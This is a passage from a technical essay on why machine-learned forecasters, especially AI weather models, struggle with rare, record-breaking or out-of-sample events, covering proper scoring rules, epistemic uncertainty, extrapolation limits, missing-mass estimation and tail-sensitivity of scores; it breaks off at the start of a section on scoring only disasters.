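# Missing Training Data, Epistemic Uncertainty and the Failure of Learned Forecasters on Rare and Unseen Events

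## Learned forecasters, their scores and two kinds of uncertainty

A learned forecaster is a system whose forecasts come from parameters fitted to past cases. Weather forecasting is the clearest example. For half a century meteorologists relied on numerical weather prediction, in which a computer starts from current conditions and solves the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time. Since 2022 neural networks such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet have forecast the weather without those equations. Their developers trained them on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Such networks now match or beat numerical weather prediction on most headline measures. GraphCast did better than ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast on 90% of 1,380 verification targets, as Messori, Lau and colleagues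 note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026).

Headline results of this kind average over the globe and over every day available for testing. People need a forecast most on the few days that bring a flood, a deadly heatwave or a violent storm, and the historical record contains few such days, or none as severe as the one being forecast. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events, although only a handful of those studies address such events explicitly. Gaps in the training data are a plausible cause, since a system can hardly learn from events missing from its training data. This explanation is hard to test because "missing" covers several different situations, and other faults can produce the same bad forecasts.

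### How a forecaster learns from past cases

Training starts from a list of past cases. Each pairs an input $x_j$ (the state of the atmosphere on some day, say) with the outcome $y_j$ that followed. For any setting of its parameters $\theta$, the forecaster turns the input into a forecast $P_{\theta,x_j}$, which may be a full probability distribution. A scoring rule $S$ then assigns a penalty according to the forecast and the outcome. The developer's computer adjusts the parameters until the average penalty over all $n$ cases is as low as it can get:

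$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(P_{\theta,x_j},\,y_j)$$

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out this procedure and the condition that makes it sensible, which is that the penalty should be a proper scoring rule. This means that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If $Q$ is the true distribution and $S(P,Q)$ is the average penalty for a forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$, then a proper rule satisfies $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$ for every $P$. The rule is strictly proper if only $P = Q$ attains the minimum. Some statisticians, including Gneiting and Raftery in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), write the same rules as rewards for the forecaster to maximise, which only changes the sign.

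For an event that either happens ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome, $(p-y)^2$. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Minimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common method in statistics for estimating a distribution.

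Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a flood on days when the true probability is 10%, and a rival gives a 30% chance on the same days.

| Score | Forecast | Penalty if it floods | Penalty if it does not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Brier | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Logarithmic | 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Logarithmic | 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

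The true forecast has the lower average penalty under both rules. On flood days, though, the rival forecaster who overstated the danger receives a smaller penalty. Propriety is a guarantee about averages over all days, so it doesn't apply when forecasters are compared only on flood days.

Rainfall, temperature and wind are quantities, and for these meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write $F(x)$ for the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most $x$. Then

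$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for values of $x$ at or above the outcome and 0 below it. In effect the formula takes the Brier score for "at most $x$" at every threshold and adds the results up. Take an ensemble forecast, a set of simulated outcomes that together represent a distribution, with just two members: 10 mm and 20 mm of rain. If 30 mm falls, the forecast probability of "at most $x$" is 0.5 between 10 and 20 mm and 1 between 20 and 30 mm, while the indicator is still 0. The penalty is 10 × 0.25 + 10 × 1 = 12.5 mm. For a forecast of one value the CRPS reduces to the absolute error.

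Many of the early AI weather models issue a single value for each place and time, and they were often trained to minimize squared error. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the distribution, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). A model trained well on squared error therefore reports the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes possible given the inputs. If a storm will bring either nothing or 100 mm of rain with equal chance, the best forecast under squared error is 50 mm, even though neither outcome produces that amount.

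### A tested coin and an untossed one

If laboratory testing has left no doubt that a coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. A forecaster with no reason to favour either side also gives 1/2 for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show the calculation in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where averaging over every possible bias, all equally likely, gives the same probability as certainty that the coin is fair.

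Suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. The forecast for the tested coin stays at 1/2, while the forecast for the bent coin moves to 3/4 if all biases were considered equally likely at the start. The uncertainty about the tested coin is aleatoric: it remains, given the inputs, even when the true probabilities are known. The untossed bent coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data or better theory could reduce. The difference doesn't matter to someone who must call a single toss, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it matters once it is possible to decline the bet, postpone it or collect more data first. They also quote a weather example with the same structure, in which one forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while another's best estimate is 20% but is uncertain for lack of data.

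Epistemic uncertainty has two sources in their account. The family of models that the developer chose may not contain the true model, and limited data may lead to the wrong choice within that family. Large neural networks are so flexible that the first source shrinks, at least while the process that generates the data doesn't change. The second tends to grow with that flexibility, especially where data are sparse.

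The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the information available. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random to someone who sees only the table but predictable in principle to someone who tracks the die's motion in enough detail. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2022) showed an audience 36 numbers that look like noise, beginning 116, 304, 194, 341. Each number after the first is the remainder when the previous one times 237 is divided by 971, so anyone who knows the rule can work out that the 37th is 74. Some researchers think the division between the two kinds of uncertainty is too crude. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that the machine-learning literature uses each of the two words for several distinct mathematical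 quantities. They prefer to ask how much new data would reduce uncertainty about a given decision, which is the part of the distinction that matters for rare events.

### Four ways for an event to be scarce or absent

If you roll a die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that you won't roll a six. The six would then be missing from the sample even though the die could have produced it, whereas a seven would be missing however many times you rolled. Statisticians describe this difference using support, the set of inputs or outcomes to which the process that produced the training data gives positive probability. Weather has examples of both cases, and of two others.

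Some extremes are rare, but the training data still contain examples to learn from. Developers trained several of the best-known networks on 37 years of daily weather, from 1979 to 2015. If a town exceeds a certain temperature on one day in a hundred, that period includes about 135 such days. They cluster into a smaller number of hot spells, so they carry less information than 135 separate events would.

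Other events are possible but absent from the sample. Climate scientists call them gray swans. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generated such events with a weather model. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which tracked north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would turn it toward the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm followed a track like Sandy's and reached a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower, making it more intense. The argument that such a storm is possible depends on the model that simulated it. If the model is right, the storm is missing from the historical record by chance, and a longer record of the same climate would eventually contain one like it.

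An out-of-support event is one that the process behind the training data could not have produced, however long the sample. Clear examples are hard to find in weather, and the nearest come from a changed climate. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) placed the atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) from the 2017 Oroville Dam episode in California in a "future" climate, with a physics-based simulation as the reference. In two of the AI models, AFNO and especially SFNO, almost the entire signal had vanished at a lead time of 24 hours. A finite sample cannot distinguish an event with zero probability from one with a very small probability, so we cannot know which describes such a state in the climate of recent decades. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) separates the two problems because, in practice, forecasting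 a rare storm next week is a different task from working out how the atmosphere responds to forcing it has never undergone.

The fourth situation, a local record, is easy to mistake for a gray swan. It exceeds anything in the historical data for one place and month, but may be common elsewhere. On 16 April 2024 Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, and one station in the United Arab Emirates measured 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The storm's rainfall was roughly twice the largest in the region's training data, but GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute the success to dynamically similar storms elsewhere in the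 training set, and call the effect translocation. For a network trained only on the Gulf, this storm would have been a gray swan. Whether an event counts as missing therefore depends on the training set and on what the forecaster can treat as similar.

### The claim and its rivals

With those terms in hand, the suspicion about missing data becomes a claim in four steps.

1. Missing data leaves several answers open. Where the past holds few or no cases of an event, forecasters with different parameters can fit the record about equally well and disagree about how likely or how severe the event is.
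2. The average score does not choose among them. Past cases make up the whole of the average, so an error about something that hardly ever happened barely registers in it.
3. The forecaster gives one answer without signalling ignorance. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network without strong storms for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), its forecasts of such storms were badly wrong and carried no warning of it.
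4. Decisions about extremes depend on that answer. Evacuations, for example, depend on forecasts of a cyclone's position and strength several days ahead.

The first step is the most open to dispute. Ordinary weather obeys the same physics as extreme weather, so a network that learned the underlying relationships from mild storms might be able to apply them to violent ones without having trained on any. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports the concern that learned models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data, and re-examines it using 178 tropical cyclones. *Beyond the record* (2026) acknowledges that relationships learned from finite samples may not hold in unobserved conditions, but presents its results as a challenge to the view that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

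When a forecaster fails on an extreme event, missing data is only one possible cause. Another is irreducible noise. If the inputs leave a wide range of outcomes possible, a forecaster trained on squared error will predict their average and fall short of the extremes, however many extremes its training data contained. The model may also have the wrong form, so that no setting of its parameters reproduces a sharp peak or a steep gradient. The world may have changed since the data were collected. Messori and colleagues note, for example, that a warming climate now breaks records much more often than a stable one would. Or the evaluation may be at fault, because judging forecasts only on the extremes that occurred rewards forecasters who exaggerate, a problem that Lerch and colleagues named the forecaster's dilemma.

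More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a single bad forecast seldom shows which ones apply. But they imply different remedies. If missing data is the cause, adding the missing events to the training set should fix the forecast, and removing them should make it fail again. More cases of the same kind would help little if the cause is irreducible noise or the wrong form of model, and not at all if the evaluation is faulty. A change in the world is harder to distinguish from missing data, because new data would help in both cases.

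## How missing data leaves a forecast undetermined

Missing data can explain bad forecasts only if several different answers fit the few available observations about equally well. The simplest example is a record of an event that had many chances to happen and never did.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

A flood barrier that has closed 1,000 times without failing could still fail, even though its observed failure rate is zero and zero is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes this record most probable. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that complications are likewise still possible in operations that have produced none so far.

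Bayesian statistics avoids the zero by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure probability $p$ was before anyone looked at the record. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $r$ failures in $n$ trials the updated distribution is again a beta distribution. Its mean is the forecast probability of failure on the next trial:

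$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+n}$$

The prior therefore acts like $a+b$ imaginary earlier trials, $a$ of them failures. A uniform prior ($a=b=1$) treats every value of $p$ as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior ($a=b=\tfrac{1}{2}$), another standard choice for representing ignorance about $p$, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With no failures in 1,000 closings, the uniform prior gives an estimated failure probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.001, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005.

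We can set an upper limit on the failure probability $p$ without a prior. The chance of 1,000 closings without a failure is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. At any higher failure rate, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, the 95% upper limit after $n$ closings without a failure is about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Statisticians call this the Rule of Three, and Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 patients.

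The record counts strongly against failure rates above one in 333 but hardly discriminates among lower ones. It is only about 1.6 times as probable if the barrier fails once in 2,000 closings as if it fails once in 1,000. The prior settles most of what remains, until failures start to appear:

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Forecast, uniform prior | Forecast, Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
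| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.0105 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.1008 | 0.1004 | 1.004 |

Trials without failures do not have this effect. After 10,000 closings without a failure, the two forecasts would be 0.0001 and 0.00005. Both are much smaller, but one is still twice the other.

Other priors disagree by far more than that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent for radiology that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. A uniform prior gives the new agent a risk of 1/169, or 0.6%, which is four times the old agent's risk despite the clean record. The estimate is this high because the uniform prior puts half its weight on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. A prior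 centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives 0.022%, about 27 times less.

The choice of how to estimate a rate from a record with no events can change a diagnosis. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The false-positive rate therefore had to be estimated without any observed false positives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate was zero, she certainly had it. Under a prior that the three researchers assessed with medical experts, the chance was about 5%. At the upper limit from the Rule of Three, which people use to be cautious, the chance was about 2%, the most reassuring of the three results.

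Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should put everything they know into the prior and report the whole resulting distribution. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, object that no single distribution can fully express ignorance, and prefer to use sets of distributions. For the flood barrier, such a set might come from the symmetric beta priors with $a$ between 0 and 1, which give forecasts from almost 0 up to 0.001. This range represents what the record supports more fairly than a single distribution does, but the analyst still has to decide which priors to include. If the set included every prior, the range would never narrow, because one of those priors would put all its probability on a failure rate of nine in ten, and no data could change its forecast.

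### A straight line past its data

Forecasters also face inputs beyond the range of their record. Simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to $n$ past cases, has a formula for the uncertainty of such a forecast. If outcomes scatter around the line with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a forecast at input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{S_{xx}}\right),\qquad S_{xx}=\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

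where $\bar{x}$ is the average input in the record. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, explains the two components. The 1 is the aleatoric part, the scatter of individual outcomes. The other two terms are epistemic: they reflect uncertainty about where the line runs, which grows with distance from the average input.

Imagine a town behind a levee, where an engineer measures how much water seeps under the levee each day. She has 100 readings at river levels spread evenly from 0 to 5 m. Seepage rises by 200 cubic metres a day for each metre of river level, with a scatter of $\sigma = 50$, and she wants a forecast for a river at 10 m. The average level is 2.5 m and $S_{xx}$ is about 212.5, so the bracket in the formula comes to

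$$1+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{7.5^2}{212.5}\approx 1.275$$

The square root is 1.13, so at twice the highest level ever measured, the standard deviation is only 13% larger than the scatter around a perfectly known line. Her forecast is 2,000 cubic metres, with a 95% interval from about 1,890 to 2,110. With 10,000 readings over the same 5 m, the increase would fall to about 0.1%.

If the levee is 5 m high, a river at 10 m pours over the top and floods the town. Little of the water behind the levee then comes from seepage, and the forecast is wrong by orders of magnitude. The formula accounts for uncertainty about the height and slope of the line, but it is valid only if the line continues. More readings below 5 m would make the engineer more confident in the forecast without correcting it.

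Penn State's course therefore restricts the formula to inputs within the model's scope. A companion page, *Extrapolation*, describes a real failure at the same relative distance beyond the data. Researchers counted bacterial colonies at urine concentrations from 0 to 5.80 ml per plate and fitted a rising line. The line predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml, but they observed about 15.1 when they tested that concentration.

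### Two hypotheses that no record can separate

The engineer's difficulty is an instance of a general result. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the seepage line continues at all river levels, and let $H_2$ be the hypothesis that the same line holds up to 5 m and the levee overflows above it. Suppose that the process behind her data never produces a level above 5 m. Write $q(x)$ for the probability of recording level $x$, which is the same under both hypotheses. For independent readings $D$, the likelihood of a hypothesis, meaning the probability it gives to the data, is

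$$P(D\mid H)=\prod_{j=1}^{n} q(x_j)\,p(y_j\mid x_j,H)$$

Every $x_j$ is at most 5 m, where the two hypotheses give the same probabilities, so every factor in the product is the same. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\cdot\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Someone who began at nine to one in favour of the line will still be at nine to one after a million readings.

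The same proof applies beyond straight lines to any two forecasters, including neural networks, that agree on every case the training process could produce. They receive the same penalty on each of those cases under any scoring rule, so the training score gives no basis for choosing between them. Which forecaster training produces depends on the developer's other choices, such as the network's architecture and the starting values of its parameters.

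New readings below 5 m can change the line's forecast for 10 m, but not the odds that the line stops holding above 5 m. If they show that the slope is 200 rather than 300, for example, the forecast drops by 1,000 cubic metres.

The flood barrier is different because its two candidate failure rates disagree about closings that could actually occur. A thousand clean closings favour the lower rate by only 1.6 to 1, but 10,000 would favour it by about 149 to 1. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, calls this kind of difficulty statistical, since it comes from having a finite sample. The levee poses what he calls an identification problem, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. Out-of-support events create identification problems. A gray swan is a statistical problem in principle, but in practice a once-in-a-thousand-years storm leaves forecasters in much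 the same position as an identification problem would, because their training record covers only decades.

Some models at least widen their forecasts when the data run out. A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves, under which outcomes at nearby inputs are closely correlated and outcomes at distant inputs hardly at all. In a common version the correlation between the curve's values at $x$ and $x'$ is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is a length scale. If the prior has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ everywhere, the forecast of the curve at a new input has

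$$\text{mean}=m+k^{\top}A^{-1}(y-m),\qquad \text{variance}=s^2-k^{\top}A^{-1}k$$

Here $y$ lists the readings, $A$ contains their covariances with one another (noise included), and $k$ contains their covariances with the new value. Far from the data, every entry of $k$ is close to zero, so the forecast returns to the prior mean and variance. With a length scale of 1 m, the correlation between the curve's values at 10 m and at the nearest reading, 5 m, is about four in a million.

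At 10 m this model would show wide uncertainty where the regression line shows almost none, but that width comes from the prior. If the engineer had set the length scale to 10 m, the correlation would be 0.88 and the forecast would again rely on the old readings. And if her prior allowed for seepage only a few hundred cubic metres above or below its mean, a forecast that returned to the prior would still not prepare anyone for a flood.

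Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that a model's epistemic uncertainty will be greatest where there are no data only if a suitable prior, or an equivalent term in the training penalty, makes it so. Epistemic uncertainty should also increase with a model's flexibility, but in their experiments with three common estimation methods, the estimates were lower for larger networks.

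### How much is missing, and which events

When outcomes fall into types, the record contains some evidence about what is missing from it. Suppose an electricity company has logged the causes of 200 power cuts. Fallen branches caused 90, lightning 60, worn equipment 30 and vehicles 12, and the other eight each had a cause that appears only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next power cut will have a cause not yet on the list by dividing the number of causes seen once by the total number of power cuts, which gives 8/200, or about 4%.

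Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the reasoning behind the estimate. Remove one power cut from the log and check whether its cause would have been new to someone who knew only the other 199. This is true of exactly eight of the 200. In symbols, a type with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ cases with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ and adding up over all types gives

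$$\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}$$

which is also the expected total probability of the types missing from a sample of $n-1$ cases. Statisticians call this total the missing mass.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of unseen causes but doesn't identify them. The company's 4% might consist of a hundred trivial causes or of one kind of sabotage that would black out the whole country, and the log would look the same. The 4% is also not very precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case expected squared error of Good–Turing for $n$ independent samples is between 0.6080/$n$ and 0.6179/$n$. For 200 power cuts, that allows a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points, more than the estimate itself.

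For rare events, an error of a factor of two matters more than an error of a percentage point. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can learn the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, to within a small relative error for every possible distribution, however large the sample. They start from outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Beyond a certain point they split each outcome into two, giving one a quarter of its probability and the other three quarters, and leave open which gets which. Two such distributions can produce the same sample even though the missing mass is 40% larger under one than under the other. The theorem guarantees only a relative error of more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, and they did not try to sharpen these figures. It therefore shows that the relative error cannot always be driven to zero, but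 not how large it is in practice.

The same impossibility holds for the chance that the next value will exceed the largest seen so far, which a forecaster of records needs to know. An assumption about the distribution's shape can make estimation possible. If each probability is a fixed but unknown fraction of the one before, a forecaster can estimate that fraction from common outcomes and use it to calculate the probabilities of all rarer ones. The Good–Turing estimator also works when there are enough rare types, even if the exact shape is unknown. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility and shows that Good–Turing converges as fast as any method can when probabilities fall off as a power law.

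A language model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used the Good–Turing estimate to study false statements by language models, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the result with birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of that text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls such facts arbitrary, because a model has to observe them, and contrasts them with systematic facts, which follow from rules.

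### Whether regularity licenses extrapolation

Weather seems more systematic than birthdays because it follows physical laws and many of its quantities change smoothly. This is a reason to expect a network trained on mild storms to cope with violent ones, and the expectation is correct when the regularity holds. If the levee were 12 m high and seepage kept rising at the same rate, the engineer's forecast for 10 m would be good. Extrapolation can still succeed under the equal-likelihood proof, but its success depends on an assumption that the readings cannot test.

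Smoothness alone is a weak assumption. Manski notes that continuity makes the outcome at one input close to the outcome at a sufficiently near input, but does not specify how near is sufficient. Continuity therefore puts no limit on the outcome at 10 m, whereas a numerical limit on the slope would. For example, if seepage was 1,000 cubic metres at 5 m and never changed by more than 200 cubic metres per metre of river level, it would be between 0 and 2,000 cubic metres at 10 m. The readings up to 5 m all satisfy that slope limit, but it fails immediately above 5 m because the levee overflows.

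The engineer could try to check her assumption by fitting the line to readings below 4 m and forecasting those between 4 and 5 m. The line would pass, which is a reason to trust it a little past 4 m. Such a test can expose a bad model, but it cannot reveal a break at 5 m. More generally, Manski writes that a model's failure on the support is detectable, while its failure off the support is "inherently not detectable" from the same sampling process.

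An analyst can fill part of the gap with evidence or assumptions from outside the original readings. Readings from other rivers might include levees that overflowed, much as GraphCast's training data included storms elsewhere that resembled the one in Dubai, but the analyst then has to assume that the other places are similar enough. Physical laws add evidence from experiments far beyond any one river's record, and statistical methods of extrapolation add assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail.

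Even if the atmosphere obeys fixed equations, a neural network may not learn them. During training, it may instead learn a rule that matches the physics in mild storms but departs from it in violent ones. If the record contains only mild storms, that rule fits the data as well as the correct one.

When models agree on all the available data but disagree beyond it, Manski sees only two ways to choose between them. Researchers can judge which is more plausible or collect new data where the models disagree. The engineer, for example, could measure the height of the levee.

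## What an average score can and cannot detect

Training corrects an error only if the error raises the average penalty on past cases. When an event is rare, even a forecast that misstates its probability by a factor of a hundred may hardly raise that average.

### A hundredfold error about a rare flood

Suppose a river floods on one day in 1,000, independently of other days, and a forecaster puts the chance at one in 100,000 every day. Write $p=0.001$ for the true probability and $q=0.00001$ for the forecast. Compared with someone who reports $p$, the forecaster's expected extra penalty per day is

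$$\text{Brier: }(p-q)^2\approx 0.000001,\qquad \text{logarithmic: }p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx 0.0036$$

with the logarithmic figure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

The Brier penalty depends on the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so it penalizes this hundredfold error no more than a forecast of 50.1% when the truth is 50%. The logarithmic score is more sensitive because it depends on ratios, but it still penalizes the error only about as much as a forecast of 54% when the truth is 50%. If a change to a network's parameters lowered the average Brier penalty on ordinary days by two millionths but caused the hundredfold error, training would keep the change.

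These are expected values, and a real record can be even less informative. In 1,000 days there is a 37% chance that no flood occurs. The wrong forecaster then gets the lower penalty under both rules, because it put less probability on a flood. A single flood in those 1,000 days would reverse the ranking. Over 10,000 days the wrong forecaster still scores better about 7% of the time under the Brier score, but only 0.3% of the time under the logarithmic score. A long enough record solves this sampling problem.

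No record is long enough for an average score to test forecasts of an out-of-support event. If the process never produces an input, such as the 10 m river level behind the levee, the score cannot distinguish between rival forecasts for that input. The problem is worse when the outcome itself is impossible under that process, as with a flood higher than the old climate could produce but a warmer one can. On data from the old climate, a strictly proper scoring rule gives its lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who assigns that flood a probability of zero. More of the same data would push a well-trained forecaster closer to zero, which is correct for the old climate but wrong for the warmer one.

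### Different tails with almost the same score

The flood forecast was a single probability, but a forecast of a quantity has to get a whole tail of the distribution right. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish between forecasts whose tails behave differently.

Their criterion is tail equivalence. Two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are tail equivalent if they have the same upper endpoint (the largest possible value, which may be infinite) and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding $x$ approaches a positive, finite number as $x$ approaches that endpoint. This standard is lenient enough that a forecaster who understates every extreme probability by a factor of a hundred still passes, because the ratio approaches 1/100. The forecaster fails if the ratio goes to zero or grows without limit.

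For example, suppose the true chance that an insurance claim exceeds $x$ million dollars is $e^{-x}$. A forecaster predicts a mixture that puts 99.9% weight on this distribution and 0.1% on a heavy-tailed one, in which the chance of exceeding $x$ million dollars is $1/(1+x)^2$.

| Claim exceeds | True chance | Rival's forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 37% | 37% | 1.0 |
| $10 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1.2 |
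| $20 million | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 440,000 | 1,100 |

The ratio keeps growing, so the two forecasts are not tail equivalent. The true forecast has an expected CRPS of $500,000, and the rival's is less than three cents higher.

The general proof uses nothing but propriety. Let $Q$ be the true distribution, $H$ one with a heavier tail, and $P_\lambda=(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda H$ the mixture that contains a small share $\lambda$ of $H$. As before, $S(P,Q)$ is the expected penalty for forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. If outcomes followed the mixture, the expected penalty would be the corresponding mixture of penalties:

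$$S(P_\lambda,P_\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,S(P_\lambda,Q)+\lambda\,S(P_\lambda,H)$$

Propriety now applies twice. When outcomes follow $P_\lambda$, reporting $P_\lambda$ costs no more than reporting $Q$. When they follow $H$, reporting $P_\lambda$ costs at least as much as reporting $H$. Putting both inequalities into the equation and rearranging gives

$$0\le S(P_\lambda,Q)-S(Q,Q)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big(S(Q,H)-S(H,H)\big)$$

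The last bracket doesn't depend on $\lambda$ and is finite if the expected penalties are, so the rival's disadvantage approaches zero as $\lambda$ does. But for any $\lambda > 0$, however small, $H$ dominates far enough into the tail, and the ratio of the tails grows without limit. In the insurance example, the bound keeps the rival's extra logarithmic penalty below 0.0002 nats.

The mixture makes a tail too heavy, whereas a forecaster who has seen few extremes may well make it too light. That error also has little effect on the CRPS. Suppose another insurer declares claims above $10 million impossible and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. This adds about two cents to the expected CRPS. Under the logarithmic score, the insurer would receive an infinite penalty if one claim exceeded $10 million, but until then its penalty is slightly lower than the true forecast's.

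Brehmer and Strokorb generalised an earlier result about the CRPS from Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, which also covers versions of the score that give extra weight to the tail. Taillardat and colleagues also show that two wrong forecasts can be hard to compare. They drew outcomes from a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, and had forecasters multiply its scale and shape parameters by the same factor. In one case, the true forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.58. According to their formula, a forecaster who halves both parameters gets 0.68, and so does one who raises both by about 63%. A user could not tell from the score alone which of them was underestimating the danger.

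Scoring a property of the tail directly doesn't help. The extreme value index, which for heavy tails measures how slowly extreme probabilities fall off, takes the value of the heavier component in any mixture, even if that component makes up only one part in a million. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function has its lowest expected value only at the correct index. They also show that, under mild conditions, an analyst cannot compute the index from any finite list of well-behaved quantities that do have such a function, whereas a variance can be computed from the mean and the mean square.

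High quantiles, such as the loss that only one claim in 1,000 exceeds, do have suitable scoring functions. So does Expected Shortfall, the average loss beyond such a quantile, if the forecaster also reports the quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want these quantities, and that the index mainly helps in extrapolating to them.

Under the theorem, a strictly proper rule can still expose any particular wrong forecast, given enough data from the process. But for any fixed sample size, there is always a wrong tail that the sample will probably miss. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, object that this problem is hardly specific to extremes. The same mixture can give a forecast any variance while barely changing its score. In the insurance example, the rival forecast has infinite variance,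 although the true variance is 1. They argue that no scoring rule can assess parts of the distribution that the data do not cover, and that average scores remain useful for forecasts of quantities such as the largest daily rainfall each year. The theorem therefore seems to describe a limit of finite data more than a defect of scores.

Combining several scoring rules, so that one might catch a wrong tail that another misses, does not solve the problem, as Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose a collection of rules were strong enough that every forecast with too heavy a tail scored worse than the truth by at least some fixed margin on one of them. Then, whenever the true tail is heavier than the forecast's, the forecast's largest shortfall across the collection would be infinite. Such a collection could not be used to rank two forecasts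 with wrong tails, and ranking imperfect forecasts is the reason for using scores.

### Why scoring only the disasters rewards exaggeration

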